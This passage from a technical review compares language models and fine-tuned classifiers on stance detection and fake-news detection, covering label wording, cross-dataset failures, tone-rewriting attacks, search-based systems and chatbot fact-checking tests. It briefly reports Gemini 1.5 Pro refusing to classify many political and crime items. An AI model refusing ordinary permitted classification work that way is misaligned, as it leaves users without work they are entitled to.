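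Models from other companies also rarely apply such labels when a text contains too little information. In *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026) asked three models whether 600 short political claims were fake news, using four published definitions. Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B and Claude Sonnet 5 each answered "include" for at most 2.8% of the claims under any definition. Some of the definitions depend on facts about the news outlet, which a one-sentence claim doesn't contain.

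Sonnet 5's answers in that experiment were also erratic. With five of the six prompts, it gave nearly every claim the same label, but the label changed from prompt to prompt. When the researchers resent one batch of 50 claims with the same prompt, all 50 labels changed from "indeterminate" to "exclude". The model was evidently labelling the batch as a whole, so those labels contain little information about individual claims.

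Nobody has tested the safety explanation directly. One test would be to give Sonnet the claim and the annotators' definitions, then ask whether the comment agrees with the claim, disagrees with it or does neither. If Sonnet then found most of the belief comments, the original wording would be the likely cause. Comparing versions of an open model with and without safety training would be a more direct test.

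### "Agree" or "support"

Label wording affects stance classification even when the words mean nearly the same thing. In *Multilingual and Multi-Domain Rumour Stance Classification*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Sheffield, Li (2026) changed only the label words in the prompt, for example from "support" to "agree". On the RumourEval 2019 validation data, Llama 3 8B had a wF2 of 0.286 with the worst set of words, 0.521 with the official SDQC labels and 0.659 with the best set. The 0.659 is the best of many attempts on the same data, so it overstates what a developer could expect on new replies.

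Changing the order of the labels or making them longer had much less effect on average. Some label words made a model repeat the same answer. For example, on a dataset of tweets, Flan-T5, an open model from Google, nearly always chose "support" when the options were "support", "deny" and "neither".

Adding a definition doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) swapped the definitions of protest types in a prompt, so the label "rally" might come with the definition of a march. Mistral 7B chose the label that matched the new definition 11% of the time and the original label 56% of the time. Fine-tuning on the original labels made the model even less likely to follow the swapped definitions.

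Mamaev and colleagues found, in contrast, that changing a definition altered more labels than rewording it did. Their definitions were all plausible meanings of the same term, while the swapped definitions contradicted the label's name. A definition can probably refine what a model takes a label to mean, but it may not override the name. It would therefore be safer to rename the label "spreads misinformation" as well as define it.

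Li proposes a way to choose label words without labelled data, called LOADS:

1. Make a list of candidate sets of label words, using a thesaurus and a language model.
2. Put each set into the prompt and run the model on 100 unlabelled texts.
3. Record the activations of the neurons in the model's last layer as it produces the first token of its answer, and calculate their kurtosis.
4. Choose the set of words with the lowest average kurtosis.

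Kurtosis measures how much a few extreme values dominate a set of numbers:

kurtosis = E[(a − μ)⁴] / (E[(a − μ)²])²

Here a is a neuron's activation, μ is the mean activation and E is the average over all neurons. If nine neurons out of ten have an activation of 0 and the tenth has 1, the kurtosis is about 8.1. If five have 0 and five have 1, it is 1. On most of the stance datasets, label words that produced fewer extreme activations also produced better scores, although the correlation between kurtosis and score was moderate (−0.38 for Llama 3 8B on RumourEval).

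The table shows wF2 on the RumourEval test set.

| Model | Official labels | Labels chosen by LOADS |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.349 | 0.410 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.353 | 0.364 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.478 | 0.490 |
| Flan-T5-xl (3B) | 0.384 | 0.476 |
| Flan-T5-xxl (13B) | 0.202 | 0.385 |

The method improved every model on this test, but on a dataset based on the fact-checking site Snopes, it lowered Flan-T5-xxl's macro-F1 from 0.781 to 0.691. The best words also differ between models, so a set chosen for Llama may not work well for Gemma.

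LOADS needs access to a model's activations, which companies don't provide for models such as Claude and Gemini. Developers who use those models would have to try several prompt wordings on a small labelled sample and then test the chosen one on different comments.

### Do larger models do better?

Lee and colleagues say that bigger models don't consistently do better, but among their three Llama models macro-F1 rose with size, from 0.36 to 0.42 to 0.47. The difference between the 8B and 70B models was not significant after correction for 17 comparisons, which leaves the effect of size uncertain but doesn't rule it out. With claim-specific labels, the 70B model did worse on the water claim by 10 points and better on the other two by 14 and 12. The researchers ran the 70B model in compressed form, which may have lowered its scores.

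The comparison of Sonnet with Haiku says little about size, because their order reversed when the labels changed.

Across model families, a smaller model can outperform a larger one. In *Finding Common Ground* (2025), Gemma 2 9B beat much larger models at deciding whether a text supports or opposes a claim. It was also the best of the five open models on the rumour replies in SCRum-9, which cover nine languages.

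But the strongest commercial models can do much better than small ones. Khare and colleagues had GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 label the stance of Reddit comments towards India and towards Pakistan. The models' kappa against the reference labels was between 0.66 and 0.78 on these two tasks and on sentiment. On stance, the best open model reached only 0.41 towards India and 0.46 towards Pakistan. However, the three commercial models had also voted on the disputed reference labels, so their lead over the open models is probably smaller than these figures suggest.

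### What RoBERTa's score depends on

The researchers trained and tested RoBERTa on comments about the same three claims. They balanced the test parts by claim and class, but don't mention keeping threads separate between training and testing. The 900 comments came from 62 threads, so RoBERTa had almost certainly trained on other comments from most of the threads it was tested on. It could learn, for instance, that a comment containing "photoshopped" is usually a fact-check, which would help sort the rest of the 65,173 comments but not comments about a new rumour.

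The three classes were also the same size, which is unlikely on Reddit. If most comments in a thread are off-topic, even a modest false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than there are real belief comments, which lowers precision. The experiment doesn't show which model would lose more precision.

Having GPT-4o suggest comments may have made the test easier. To check, the researchers compared BART-MNLI's confidence on the chosen comments (0.62) with its confidence on randomly picked ones (0.60) and found little difference. But BART-MNLI did no better than guessing on this task, so its confidence isn't a good measure of how hard a comment is.

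The missing thread context affected both kinds of model, but it may have hurt the prompted ones more. RoBERTa could learn from its training comments what people were arguing about, whereas Sonnet had only the comment and general knowledge.

Haiku and Flash Lite are the small, cheap models in their families. The researchers didn't test Anthropic's or Google's largest model, or any OpenAI model. They also didn't try adding labelled examples to the prompt, which had helped every open model on SCRum-9.

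### Tests of later models

Li, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?*, used newer models and gave them the target of the stance and a definition of each label, both of which the Reddit prompt left out. In September 2026, they tested GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and two cheaper models, with reasoning turned off. They also tested Jev, a commercial model built to choose from a fixed list of options, and fine-tuned two versions of Qwen2.5 for comparison.

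One test used VAST, a collection of 3,006 English texts labelled by whether the writer is for, against or neutral towards a topic. The other used ZS-CSD, a collection of 2,584 Chinese conversations, and gave the models all the earlier turns. The scores are macro-F1.

| Model | VAST (English texts) | ZS-CSD (Chinese conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 0.781 | 0.736 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.745 | 0.724 |
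| Jev | 0.779 | 0.584 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.740 | 0.569 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.738 | 0.532 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, fine-tuned | 0.745 | 0.561 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 0.799 | 0.609 |

The larger fine-tuned model scored slightly higher than GPT-5.6 on the English texts, but GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 5 beat it by more than 11 points on the Chinese conversations. None of the targets in the Chinese test appeared in the training data, while VAST's test mixes familiar targets with new ones. This supports the idea that fine-tuning works best when the training data cover the same subjects as the test, as they did for RoBERTa on Reddit. Each fine-tuned model's scores come from a single training run, and a newer or larger fine-tuned model might do better.

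GPT-5.6 confused support with opposition in only 35 of its 655 errors on the Chinese conversations, compared with 462 such errors for Qwen3.8-Flash. Its other 620 errors involved the neutral class. GPT-4 had similar trouble with comments in RumourEval, and Sonnet 4.6 did worse than RoBERTa on "other" even with claim-specific labels. Strong prompted models seem to be worse at detecting whether someone has taken a position than at identifying which side they are on.

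Refusals were again rare. The only one in these tests came from Qwen3.8-Flash, whose content filter rejected a single VAST item.

In *StanceEval 2026* (2026), a competition whose baselines included models built for Arabic, the ranking of the baselines also depended on the score used. Qwen 2.5, prompted without examples, had the best average F1 over "favour" and "against" of any baseline in both parts of the competition. In one part, however, the Arabic encoder MARBERT had the best accuracy of the baselines, 0.691.

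## Detectors tested on other datasets and on rewritten text

RoBERTa led on the Reddit comments in a test that used the same three claims as its training data. A newsroom also has to judge stories about new events from sources it hasn't seen before. On these stories, fine-tuned fake-news detectors are often little more accurate than random guessing. Prompted models keep more of their accuracy, but their training data may have included how the stories turned out, and rewording an article can change their verdicts.

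### An Urdu detector that called almost everything fake

In *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026), Muhammad Abdullah Haroon fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa on Ax-to-Grind, a dataset of 10,083 Urdu news articles, and tested it without further training on Notri-Fact, which has 13,388. About half the articles in each dataset are fake. The model had a macro-F1 of 0.929 on held-out articles from Ax-to-Grind. On Notri-Fact, it labelled 99.7% of the articles fake and was right half the time. A model fine-tuned on Notri-Fact and tested on Ax-to-Grind did much better, with a macro-F1 of 0.771.

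The paper reports a macro-F1 of 0.005 for the failed transfer, which must be a mistake. With two classes, a classifier with 50% accuracy can't have a macro-F1 below 0.33. The reported figure matches the F1 for the real class alone. The model was still useless on Notri-Fact, but it did no worse than a program that always answers "fake".

Haroon blames article length. In Ax-to-Grind, fake articles average 117 words and real ones 35, so a model trained on it could do well by learning that long articles are fake. In Notri-Fact, both kinds average 160 to 170 words, and a model that followed this rule would call nearly all of them fake, as this one did. A model trained on Notri-Fact would not learn the rule, which would explain why the reverse transfer worked better.

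To check this, Haroon cut every Ax-to-Grind article to at most 50 words, then retrained and retested the model. Macro-F1 barely fell, to 0.922. Haroon considers this consistent with the length explanation, but the score should have fallen further if the model relied heavily on length. Perhaps the first 50 words contain other clues that are nearly as useful, or perhaps enough of the length difference remained, since a long fake article would now have exactly 50 words and a typical real one about 35.

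The bigger problem is that the 50-word test used only Ax-to-Grind, so it can't show why the model failed on Notri-Fact. A better test would cut the articles in both datasets to 50 words, train on one and test on the other. If the model still called nearly everything fake, length would not be the main cause. The cause might instead be subject matter, because the most common words in Ax-to-Grind concern geopolitics, while Notri-Fact also covers cricket and film. It might also be the sources, because the real articles in Ax-to-Grind come from news websites and the fake ones from fact-checking sites and social media captions.

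### English datasets and the Reuters style

Haroon repeated the experiment in English with WELFake and ISOT. XLM-RoBERTa scored 0.986 when trained and tested on WELFake, and 1.000 when trained and tested on ISOT. It was 50% accurate when trained on either dataset and tested on the other. The published macro-F1 scores for these cross-dataset tests, 0.006 from WELFake to ISOT and 0.251 from ISOT to WELFake, are again lower than is possible at that accuracy.

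Article length is unlikely to have caused the poor transfer between WELFake and ISOT, although the paper suggests it contributed. The model received only the first 256 tokens of each article, while articles average 1,127 tokens in WELFake and 558 in ISOT. Most would have filled the window, so the model could rarely have detected differences in length. The paper's other explanation is more convincing for a model trained on ISOT, which could learn to recognise Reuters articles and would then have few useful cues in other datasets. It is harder to see why transfer from WELFake to ISOT also failed, since WELFake includes Reuters articles too.

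Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, examined ISOT in more detail, using simple classifiers based on word frequencies. Real and fake articles never share a value in the dataset's subject field, so a classifier given only that field had an F1 of 1.000. The word "Reuters" appears in 99.2% of the real articles and almost none of the fake ones. In an ordinary random split, 19.4% of the test articles also appear in the training set.

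Removing all three problems lowered F1 only from 0.994 to 0.981. After Verma deleted the 1,000 words with the largest weights, F1 was still 0.926. The difference in house style evidently runs through the whole text, so masking a few giveaway words doesn't remove it.

Verma then trained on some subjects and tested on others, measuring average precision, which is high when a model ranks fake articles above real ones and does not depend on a classification threshold. The word-frequency classifier lost 5.2 points on the new subjects. DistilBERT, which had done better on familiar subjects, lost 12.9 points. Its validation score of 0.9995 did not reveal this weakness because the validation articles covered the same subjects as the training articles.

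All the ISOT models failed on LIAR. Given one false statement and one true one, they ranked the false one as more likely to be fake only 54% to 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. LIAR is hard for every classifier that uses only the text, so its difficulty explains some of this failure.

Iceland (2023) trained 12 models on the headlines or short statements in five datasets and tested each on the other four. The six transformers mostly had an F1 near 0.50 on datasets they hadn't trained on. Older methods that combine many small decision trees did better, and Iceland concluded that traditional models generalise better.

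That conclusion is less certain than it looks. Iceland's F1 appears to be for the real class, because the paper says it would be zero on a test containing only fakes. Two of the five datasets are mostly real, so always answering "real" would give an F1 of about 0.86 on one and 0.80 on the other. AdaBoost, one of the tree methods, scored at least 0.748 on both after training on another dataset. But at most about a quarter of the headlines in these two datasets contained any of the 50 words it had learned to look for, so it probably gave most of the others the same default answer. Some of the words were also clues to the publisher, such as "york" and "breitbart", the two most useful on one dataset.

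### Prompted models on ten datasets

A prompted model has no training set to overfit. *An Experimental Comparison of the Most Popular Approaches to Fake News Detection* (Dell'Oglio, Bondielli and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this helps on ten English datasets, including celebrity stories, COVID-19 posts and reports on the Notre-Dame fire. The researchers tested each type of trained model in four ways: on the dataset it was trained on, on the other nine datasets, on all ten after training on a small sample from each, and on a tenth dataset after training on nine. The prompted models received instructions but no labelled examples, and the researchers used validation data to choose the best of three prompts. The table gives the median F1.

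| Model | Same dataset | Trained on one, tested on others | Trained on a sample of all ten | Trained on nine, tested on the tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.865 | 0.535 | 0.850 | 0.600 |
| MERMAID | not run | not run | 0.670 | 0.645 |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 0.770 | 0.770 | 0.750 | 0.770 |
| Llama 3 8B, prompted | 0.740 | 0.745 | 0.660 | 0.730 |
| Zephyr 7B, prompted | 0.645 | 0.615 | 0.620 | 0.615 |

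DeBERTa is an encoder similar to BERT, and MERMAID combines several specialised networks to handle unfamiliar subjects. The table leaves out BERT and logistic regression because their published scores in the last test are identical on all ten datasets, probably because of a copying mistake.

The prompted models' scores are fairly steady largely because of the experiment's design, since a model that isn't trained on any of the datasets is tested under nearly the same conditions each time. The more important result is that Qwen scored 0.77 on unfamiliar data, far above DeBERTa's 0.535, although DeBERTa was almost ten points ahead on familiar data. A developer with labelled articles from the right source should fine-tune, but one without them would do better with a prompt than with a detector trained on someone else's dataset.

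Qwen's advantage may come partly from memorisation. It scored 0.94 on claims about Islam, 0.86 on the Notre-Dame fire and 0.84 on COVID-19. These public datasets cover events from 2021 or earlier, and Qwen3 is much newer, so its training text could easily have included the fact-checks. Dell'Oglio and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't control for this, but argue that the effect is probably small because the models did worse when the prompt contained examples from an unrelated dataset. That is weak evidence, since irrelevant examples could also lower the scores of a model that had memorised the stories.

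The prompted models' worst results have other causes. Qwen scored 0.58 on a dataset whose "real" items are satire, and a model is unlikely to classify satire as real if it hasn't seen the labels. Neither memory nor training helped on reports from the war in Syria, where every method scored between 0.42 and 0.57.

Examples in the prompt worked better when they resembled the item under test, though not in every case. The researchers picked the six labelled items most similar to each test item from a mixed pool of all ten datasets. On the claims about Islam, this raised Qwen's score from 0.87 with random examples to 0.97, but Llama's score on PolitiFact articles fell from 0.72 to 0.60.

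### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

One way to limit the role of memory is to tell the model not to use it. For *Too Good to Be True?*, Gambarra, Jerônimo and Campelo (2025) collected 92 true articles from outlets such as Reuters and the BBC, and 92 fake ones through fact-checking sites. They told four models to ignore prior knowledge and judge only the text, including its coherence, sources and any sensational language.

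Llama 3.1 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2 each caught at least 94.6% of the fake articles, but all except Llama also called many true articles fake. Llama recognised over 90% of the true articles, Claude 57.6%, and GPT-4o and Mistral under 40%. On GossipCop, by contrast, DeepSeek V3 called nearly everything real. The four models' prompt may have encouraged suspicion, because it assigned them the role of a fake-news detector and asked them to mark false passages.

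A longer prompt that listed categories of falsehood, with an example of each, lowered Llama's accuracy from 92.9% to 79% but raised GPT-4o's slightly, to 72%. In articles that mixed true and false passages, the two best models marked roughly the right text as false only 38% of the time.

Gambarra and colleagues describe the results as consistently low, but 92.9% is a high score. As with ISOT, a model could separate the classes by style, because the true articles come from a few professional newsrooms. It is also doubtful that the instruction worked. The researchers checked by reading the models' explanations for six articles, but a fact can influence a model's answer without appearing in its explanation. Stories that began after a model's training ended would be a much better test, both here and for the Twitter rumours.

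### Altering one headline

Another kind of robustness test changes the text and keeps the label. Raza and colleagues ran one after comparing encoders and decoders on their 10,000 political articles labelled by GPT-4. The encoders did better in that comparison. The table gives F1 as a percentage.

| Model | No examples | Five examples | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | | | 89.7 |
| BERT | | | 85.2 |
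| DistilBERT | | | 84.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 55.0 | 66.1 | 80.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 47.8 | 55.7 | 77.4 |

The researchers concluded that decoders are less accurate than encoders but cope better with altered text. Their evidence comes from 15 versions of a single headline, "CDC confirms new treatment effective against flu" (the CDC is the US public health agency). The versions include a typing error, a new word order and a missing word. According to the paper, each encoder classified 10 versions correctly and each decoder classified 14 correctly.

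The scoring has a serious flaw because it treats "real" as the correct answer for all 15 versions of the headline. One version says the treatment is *not* effective, and another says the CDC *denies* that it is effective. If the original headline is real, both of these should be labelled fake. The encoders labelled both fake and lost points for it, while the decoders labelled both real. The paper's totals also don't match its individual answers, since both decoders answered "real" every time and should have scored 15.

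With those two answers corrected, BERT and RoBERTa would have 11 right, DistilBERT 12 and the decoders 13. That is a small difference, and a program that always answers "real" would do as well as the decoders. The encoders made some clear errors, such as calling a headline fake because of one misspelled word. But the test can't show whether the decoders understood the altered headlines or just favoured "real".

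### Fake news written by language models

Detectors trained on news written by people may miss fake news written by models. Iceland (2023) tested this by having Grover, an early text generator, write new headlines for fake articles from two datasets. Most of the transformers, which were trained on the original headlines, labelled only about half of the new ones fake. Some older methods did much better, but not consistently. XGBoost caught 86.7% of the new headlines about COVID-19 but only 48.6% of those from ISOT. The test included only fake headlines, so a method that labels too much news fake would also score well.

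Sabri, Hettiarachchi and Ranasinghe (2025), in *Detecting Fake News in the Era of Language Models*, used three classes instead of two: real, fake and written by a person, and fake and written by a model. They combined ISOT with a dataset that contained model-written fakes, and added 425 articles they generated with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They also prompted the same two models to classify articles, giving them one example of each class.

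| Model | Accuracy on three classes |
|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 95.2% |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 94.1% |
| Support vector machine | 91.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, three examples | 74.6% |
| Mistral 7B, three examples | 57.5% |

Mistral's score understates its ability to detect fake news. It labelled 254 of the 327 model-written fakes in the test as human-written fakes, which is wrong only about who wrote them. Its accuracy would be at least 81% if those answers counted as correct, as they might for someone who only wants to screen for false stories.

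In the training set, real articles average 528 tokens, human-written fakes 382 and model-written fakes 264, so the fine-tuned models could again use length as a clue. BERT and RoBERTa classified every ISOT article and every newly generated one correctly, which suggests that these were easy to recognise by source. RoBERTa classified 91.3% of the rest correctly.

The design also leaves out a fourth class, real news that a model wrote or edited. A classifier trained without this class can learn to treat all machine-written text as fake, so it might well flag an accurate story that a reporter tidied up with a language model.

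### Changing the tone

A detector may classify furious and calm versions of the false Ardmouth story differently if tone was correlated with the label in its training data. *Truth over Tricks* (2025) tested this kind of weakness on 16 datasets by having language models add misleading features to the news items. Trained detectors lost accuracy, while detectors built on large language models largely kept theirs.

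In *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026) used a language model to change the emotional tone of test articles, telling it to keep the facts the same. The scores are macro-F1 on balanced sets of 90 PolitiFact and 1,584 GossipCop articles.

| Model | PolitiFact, original | PolitiFact, tone changed | GossipCop, original | GossipCop, tone changed |
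|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.813 | 0.598 | 0.741 | 0.580 |
| SheepDog, fine-tuned | 0.899 | 0.784 | 0.771 | 0.706 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 0.727 | 0.677 | 0.544 | 0.504 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 0.584 | 0.533 | 0.468 | 0.414 |

The prompted models lost only four to five points, compared with 16 to 22 for RoBERTa. SheepDog, which was trained on rewritten articles, lost 6 to 11 points but was still the best model on the rewritten text. On GossipCop, the prompted models' scores could not fall much because they were already close to chance on the original text.

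A detector's F1 can also stay the same when many of its verdicts change. In a separate test, Tahmasebi and colleagues rewrote all the GossipCop articles in a negative tone, and Llama's macro-F1 stayed at 0.54. But Llama was very sensitive to tone, changing its verdict on 632 of the 1,584 articles (40%). Most of these went from "real" to "fake", including 299 of the 633 real articles that it had classified correctly before. The F1 hardly changed because the new errors on real articles roughly cancelled out the extra fakes it caught.

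Some of the changed verdicts may be correct. An expert compared 30 articles with their rewritten versions and found that the rewriting had preserved the facts in 70% to 100% of them, depending on the new tone. Negative versions preserved the facts least often, mostly because the rewriting altered quotations. A real article with an altered quotation is no longer entirely accurate, so the measured drops in performance probably overstate the detectors' weakness slightly.

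The researchers' defence, AdSent, removes tone as a clue. A language model rewrites every training article in a neutral tone, and Llama 3.1 8B trains on the rewritten versions. New articles are rewritten the same way before AdSent classifies them. On neutral versions of the PolitiFact test articles, AdSent scored 0.878 and SheepDog 0.830, a difference of about four articles. On the original PolitiFact articles, both scored 0.90.

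The gap was much larger on GossipCop, where AdSent scored 0.783 on the neutral versions and SheepDog scored 0.396. SheepDog labelled 93% of the rewritten real articles as fake. It may have detected traces of the rewriting, which would be a problem for newsrooms that edit accurate stories with a language model.

AdSent also beat SheepDog by about five points on PolitiFact articles rewritten in the style of particular publishers, although SheepDog was designed for that test. AdSent again did better when both models were trained on PolitiFact and tested on a different political dataset.

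It isn't clear how much of this comes from the neutral rewriting, because AdSent is also a much larger model than SheepDog, which builds on RoBERTa. The comparison doesn't include a Llama model fine-tuned on the original articles, which would have separated the two effects. AdSent also needs a language model to rewrite every article before classifying it, which adds computation and another chance of changing a fact.

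## Models that look up evidence before judging

Rewriting an article in a neutral tone can remove a misleading clue, but it can't add information about what happened. If the website that invented the Ardmouth spill had written its report as carefully as a good local newspaper would, the text could have been almost the same as a true report of a real spill. A classifier that processes only the text can at best estimate how often similar reports turn out to be false.

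A model with access to a search engine can look for the council's statement, the water company's notices or a laboratory result and compare them with the report. This step, called retrieval, requires no labelled examples of fake news, but it works only if someone has published the relevant facts and the model uses them well. Confirming the facts one at a time may not be enough. *Beyond the Evidence Coherence Trap* (2026) deals with fake news that tells real events in the wrong order, so the story misleads even though every event has a genuine source.

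### How ZoFia checks an article

Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *ZoFia*, describe a system that searches the web and then has several copies of one language model argue about the article. It uses no labelled articles and works as follows:

1. A small BERT model marks the names of people, places and organisations in the article.
2. The system scores each name by how central it is to the story and selects a few as keywords.
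3. It sends the keywords to a search engine as one query, which returns only pages that match all of them, and keeps the summaries and snippets of up to ten results. It also takes the first three sentences of each keyword's Wikipedia entry.
4. Copies of the language model analyse the article separately. One examines its style and another acts as an expert on its subject. A third lists the main claim and two to four supporting claims, and a fourth compares each claim with the web results.
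5. Two more copies debate, one arguing that the article is real and the other that it is fake. After each round, a judge answers "real", "fake" or "continue". If the judge is still undecided after five rounds, the answer counts as wrong.

The score in step 2 multiplies two cosine similarities:

salience = cos(**u**, **c**) × cos(**c**, **t**)

The vector **u** represents the name, **c** represents the sentence that contains it and the sentences on either side, and **t** represents the whole article. A name scores highly if it fits its passage and the passage fits the article. To avoid picking both "Ardmouth council" and "Ardmouth Borough Council", the system subtracts a penalty for similarity to the keywords already chosen. The weight on salience falls from 0.89 after the first keyword to 0.50 after the sixth, so variety matters more as the list grows.

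In one example, a gossip article cites anonymous sources saying that Jamie Foxx and Katie Holmes are about to marry. The language model DeepSeek V3 reasoned step by step from search results, found support for the relationship and accepted the marriage story too. ZoFia used the same model and results but checked the marriage claim separately, found a denial from Foxx's representative and labelled the article fake.

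### What the search and the debate add

Wu and colleagues tested ZoFia on the two parts of FakeNewsNet, with three different language models. The table gives accuracy.

| Model | PolitiFact, model alone | PolitiFact, ZoFia | GossipCop, model alone | GossipCop, ZoFia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 79.0% | 91.5% | 61.0% | 79.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.6% | 84.1% | 63.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 73.6% | 75.3% | 66.7% | 68.9% |

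The researchers treat macro-F1 as the main score, but five of the six macro-F1 scores for the models without ZoFia are impossible given the models' accuracy. For example, DeepSeek V3 has a published macro-F1 of 0.282 on GossipCop, where its accuracy is 61%. With two labels, the lowest possible macro-F1 at that accuracy is 0.379. Accuracy is therefore the safer measure of how much ZoFia helps, and it shows a large gain for DeepSeek V3 and a very small one for GPT-4o mini.

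With DeepSeek V3, ZoFia's macro-F1 was 0.879 on PolitiFact, about as good as the fine-tuned detectors in other tests on that dataset. On GossipCop it was 0.612, well below the 0.765 of Hu and colleagues' fine-tuned BERT and slightly below the 0.628 that Tian and colleagues reported for DeepSeek V3 without search. These comparisons are rough because the test items differ. ZoFia also beat ARG, the network that weighs a language model's written analyses, but that version of ARG was trained on only a few labelled examples.

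Searching didn't help every system. Two other methods that gave DeepSeek V3 access to the web scored 74.7% and 77.8% on PolitiFact, both below the model alone. A method that only used a prompt for step-by-step reasoning scored 89.7%.

To find out which parts of ZoFia matter, the researchers removed them one at a time on GossipCop.

| Version | DeepSeek V3 accuracy | DeepSeek V3 macro-F1 | Qwen3-32B accuracy | Qwen3-32B macro-F1 |
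|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 79.0% | 0.612 | 69.7% | 0.591 |
| No Wikipedia | 77.7% | 0.599 | 68.1% | 0.566 |
| No web search | 71.7% | 0.581 | 64.2% | 0.525 |
| Neither source | 71.4% | 0.583 | 62.7% | 0.509 |
| No style analysis | 77.9% | 0.589 | 67.6% | 0.546 |
| No subject expert | 76.8% | 0.573 | 66.9% | 0.544 |
| No claim checking | 79.2% | 0.605 | 67.5% | 0.552 |
| No debate | 75.0% | 0.592 | 67.1% | 0.541 |

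Web search made the largest difference to accuracy. Even without either retrieval source, DeepSeek V3 scored ten points higher in ZoFia than alone, so over half of its gain came from the analyses and the debate. All of Qwen's gain came from retrieval.

Oddly, removing the claim-checking step, which compares the claims with the web results, barely affected DeepSeek V3, while removing the web results lowered its performance by seven points. The debaters may get enough from the search results directly. Another possibility is that a claim checker with no results answers "not enough information" so often that it misleads the debaters. The researchers didn't repeat the test on PolitiFact, where evidence should matter more than it does for celebrity gossip.

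### Chatbots and offline classifiers in 2024

An earlier comparison seemed to show a large advantage for models with web access. Xu and Li (2024), in *A Comparative Study of Offline Models and Online LLMs*, collected 335 news items from 2023 and 2024, 280 of them fake, from X and fact-checking sites such as PolitiFact. They tested three offline systems and four newer chatbots, which they described as having access to current information. They simply asked the chatbots whether each item was real or fake.

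The published F1 scores use two different formulas. The offline systems' scores match the F1 for real items only, while the scores for GPT-4o, Claude and Llama match macro-F1. The last column puts all six on the same scale.

| Model | Accuracy | Published F1 | Macro-F1, worked out from the published scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDFEND, trained on Weibo21 | 0.837 | 0.557 | 0.73 |
| Classifier trained on Reddit posts | 0.870 | 0.644 | 0.78 |
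| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.861 | 0.623 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o | 0.946 | 0.903 | 0.90 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.922 | 0.829 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.949 | 0.914 | 0.91 |

The chatbots still did better, but by much less than the published scores suggest. Always answering "fake" would have been right 83.6% of the time, the same accuracy as MDFEND. The fourth chatbot, Gemini 1.5 Pro, refused to answer many items about politics and crime.

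Claude's scores imply that it caught about 278 of the 280 fake items but recognised only about 31 of the 55 real ones, although Xu and Li thought it might be missing some fake news.

Web access probably doesn't explain the chatbots' lead. Anthropic didn't add web search to Claude until 2025, and Llama can search only if a developer connects it to a search tool. The offline classifiers were also weak baselines, since MDFEND was trained on Chinese social media posts. The comparison mostly shows that large models from 2024 did better than older systems on unfamiliar data. If GPT-4o did search, it could have found PolitiFact's verdicts.

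### Search-enabled chatbots on falsehoods from 2026

Chatbots now search routinely, and journalists have tested them on much newer falsehoods. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American public broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, to write 30 questions based on false stories from China, Iran and Russia that first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. NPR put the questions to six chatbots and four search engines. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than the search engines, but that the AI summaries above search results did worse.

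This is good evidence that searching helps with recent claims, since most of the stories were probably too new for the models to have learned in training. But every question contained a falsehood, so the test couldn't measure how often the chatbots reject true stories, which Claude seems to have done in 2024. Fact-checkers had also had weeks or months to publish corrections before the test.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, removed part of that advantage. From February 2026, its reporters asked Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT neutral questions about claims they were checking, just before publishing their own verdicts. The answers contained multiple errors. Some wrongly placed footage in Iran or Israel, or treated AI-generated political banners as real. Full Fact concluded that chatbots aren't a foolproof way to check claims, especially during breaking news. The claims its reporters choose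 to check are probably harder than average, and the errors with pictures may not carry over to text.

### When the search returns the verdict

A search for an old claim often finds a published fact-check of it. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on rating PolitiFact claims on the site's six-point scale. Search raised GPT-4o's macro-F1 by 0.50 on about 6,100 claims, but 46% of its answers linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim. Gemini models with search cited almost no pages and did worse than the same models without it.

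The researchers then gave the models summaries from a database of PolitiFact articles, and GPT-4o's macro-F1 reached 0.90. Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the search put the right summary among the first three results for 96% of claims. The score therefore measures how well a model finds and repeats a verdict. This ability is useful when an old rumour returns, but the score shows little about how the model would handle a new one.

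The simplest way for benchmark designers to block leaked verdicts is to exclude fact-checking sites, as Wu and colleagues did with PolitiFact, GossipCop and Snopes. But other outlets repeat the verdicts, and *Credible, Unreliable or Leaked?* (2024) notes that leaks remain after a search excludes the claim's own fact-check. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (2022) also filters out pages containing typical fact-checking phrases, but this removes some harmless pages that discuss fake news.

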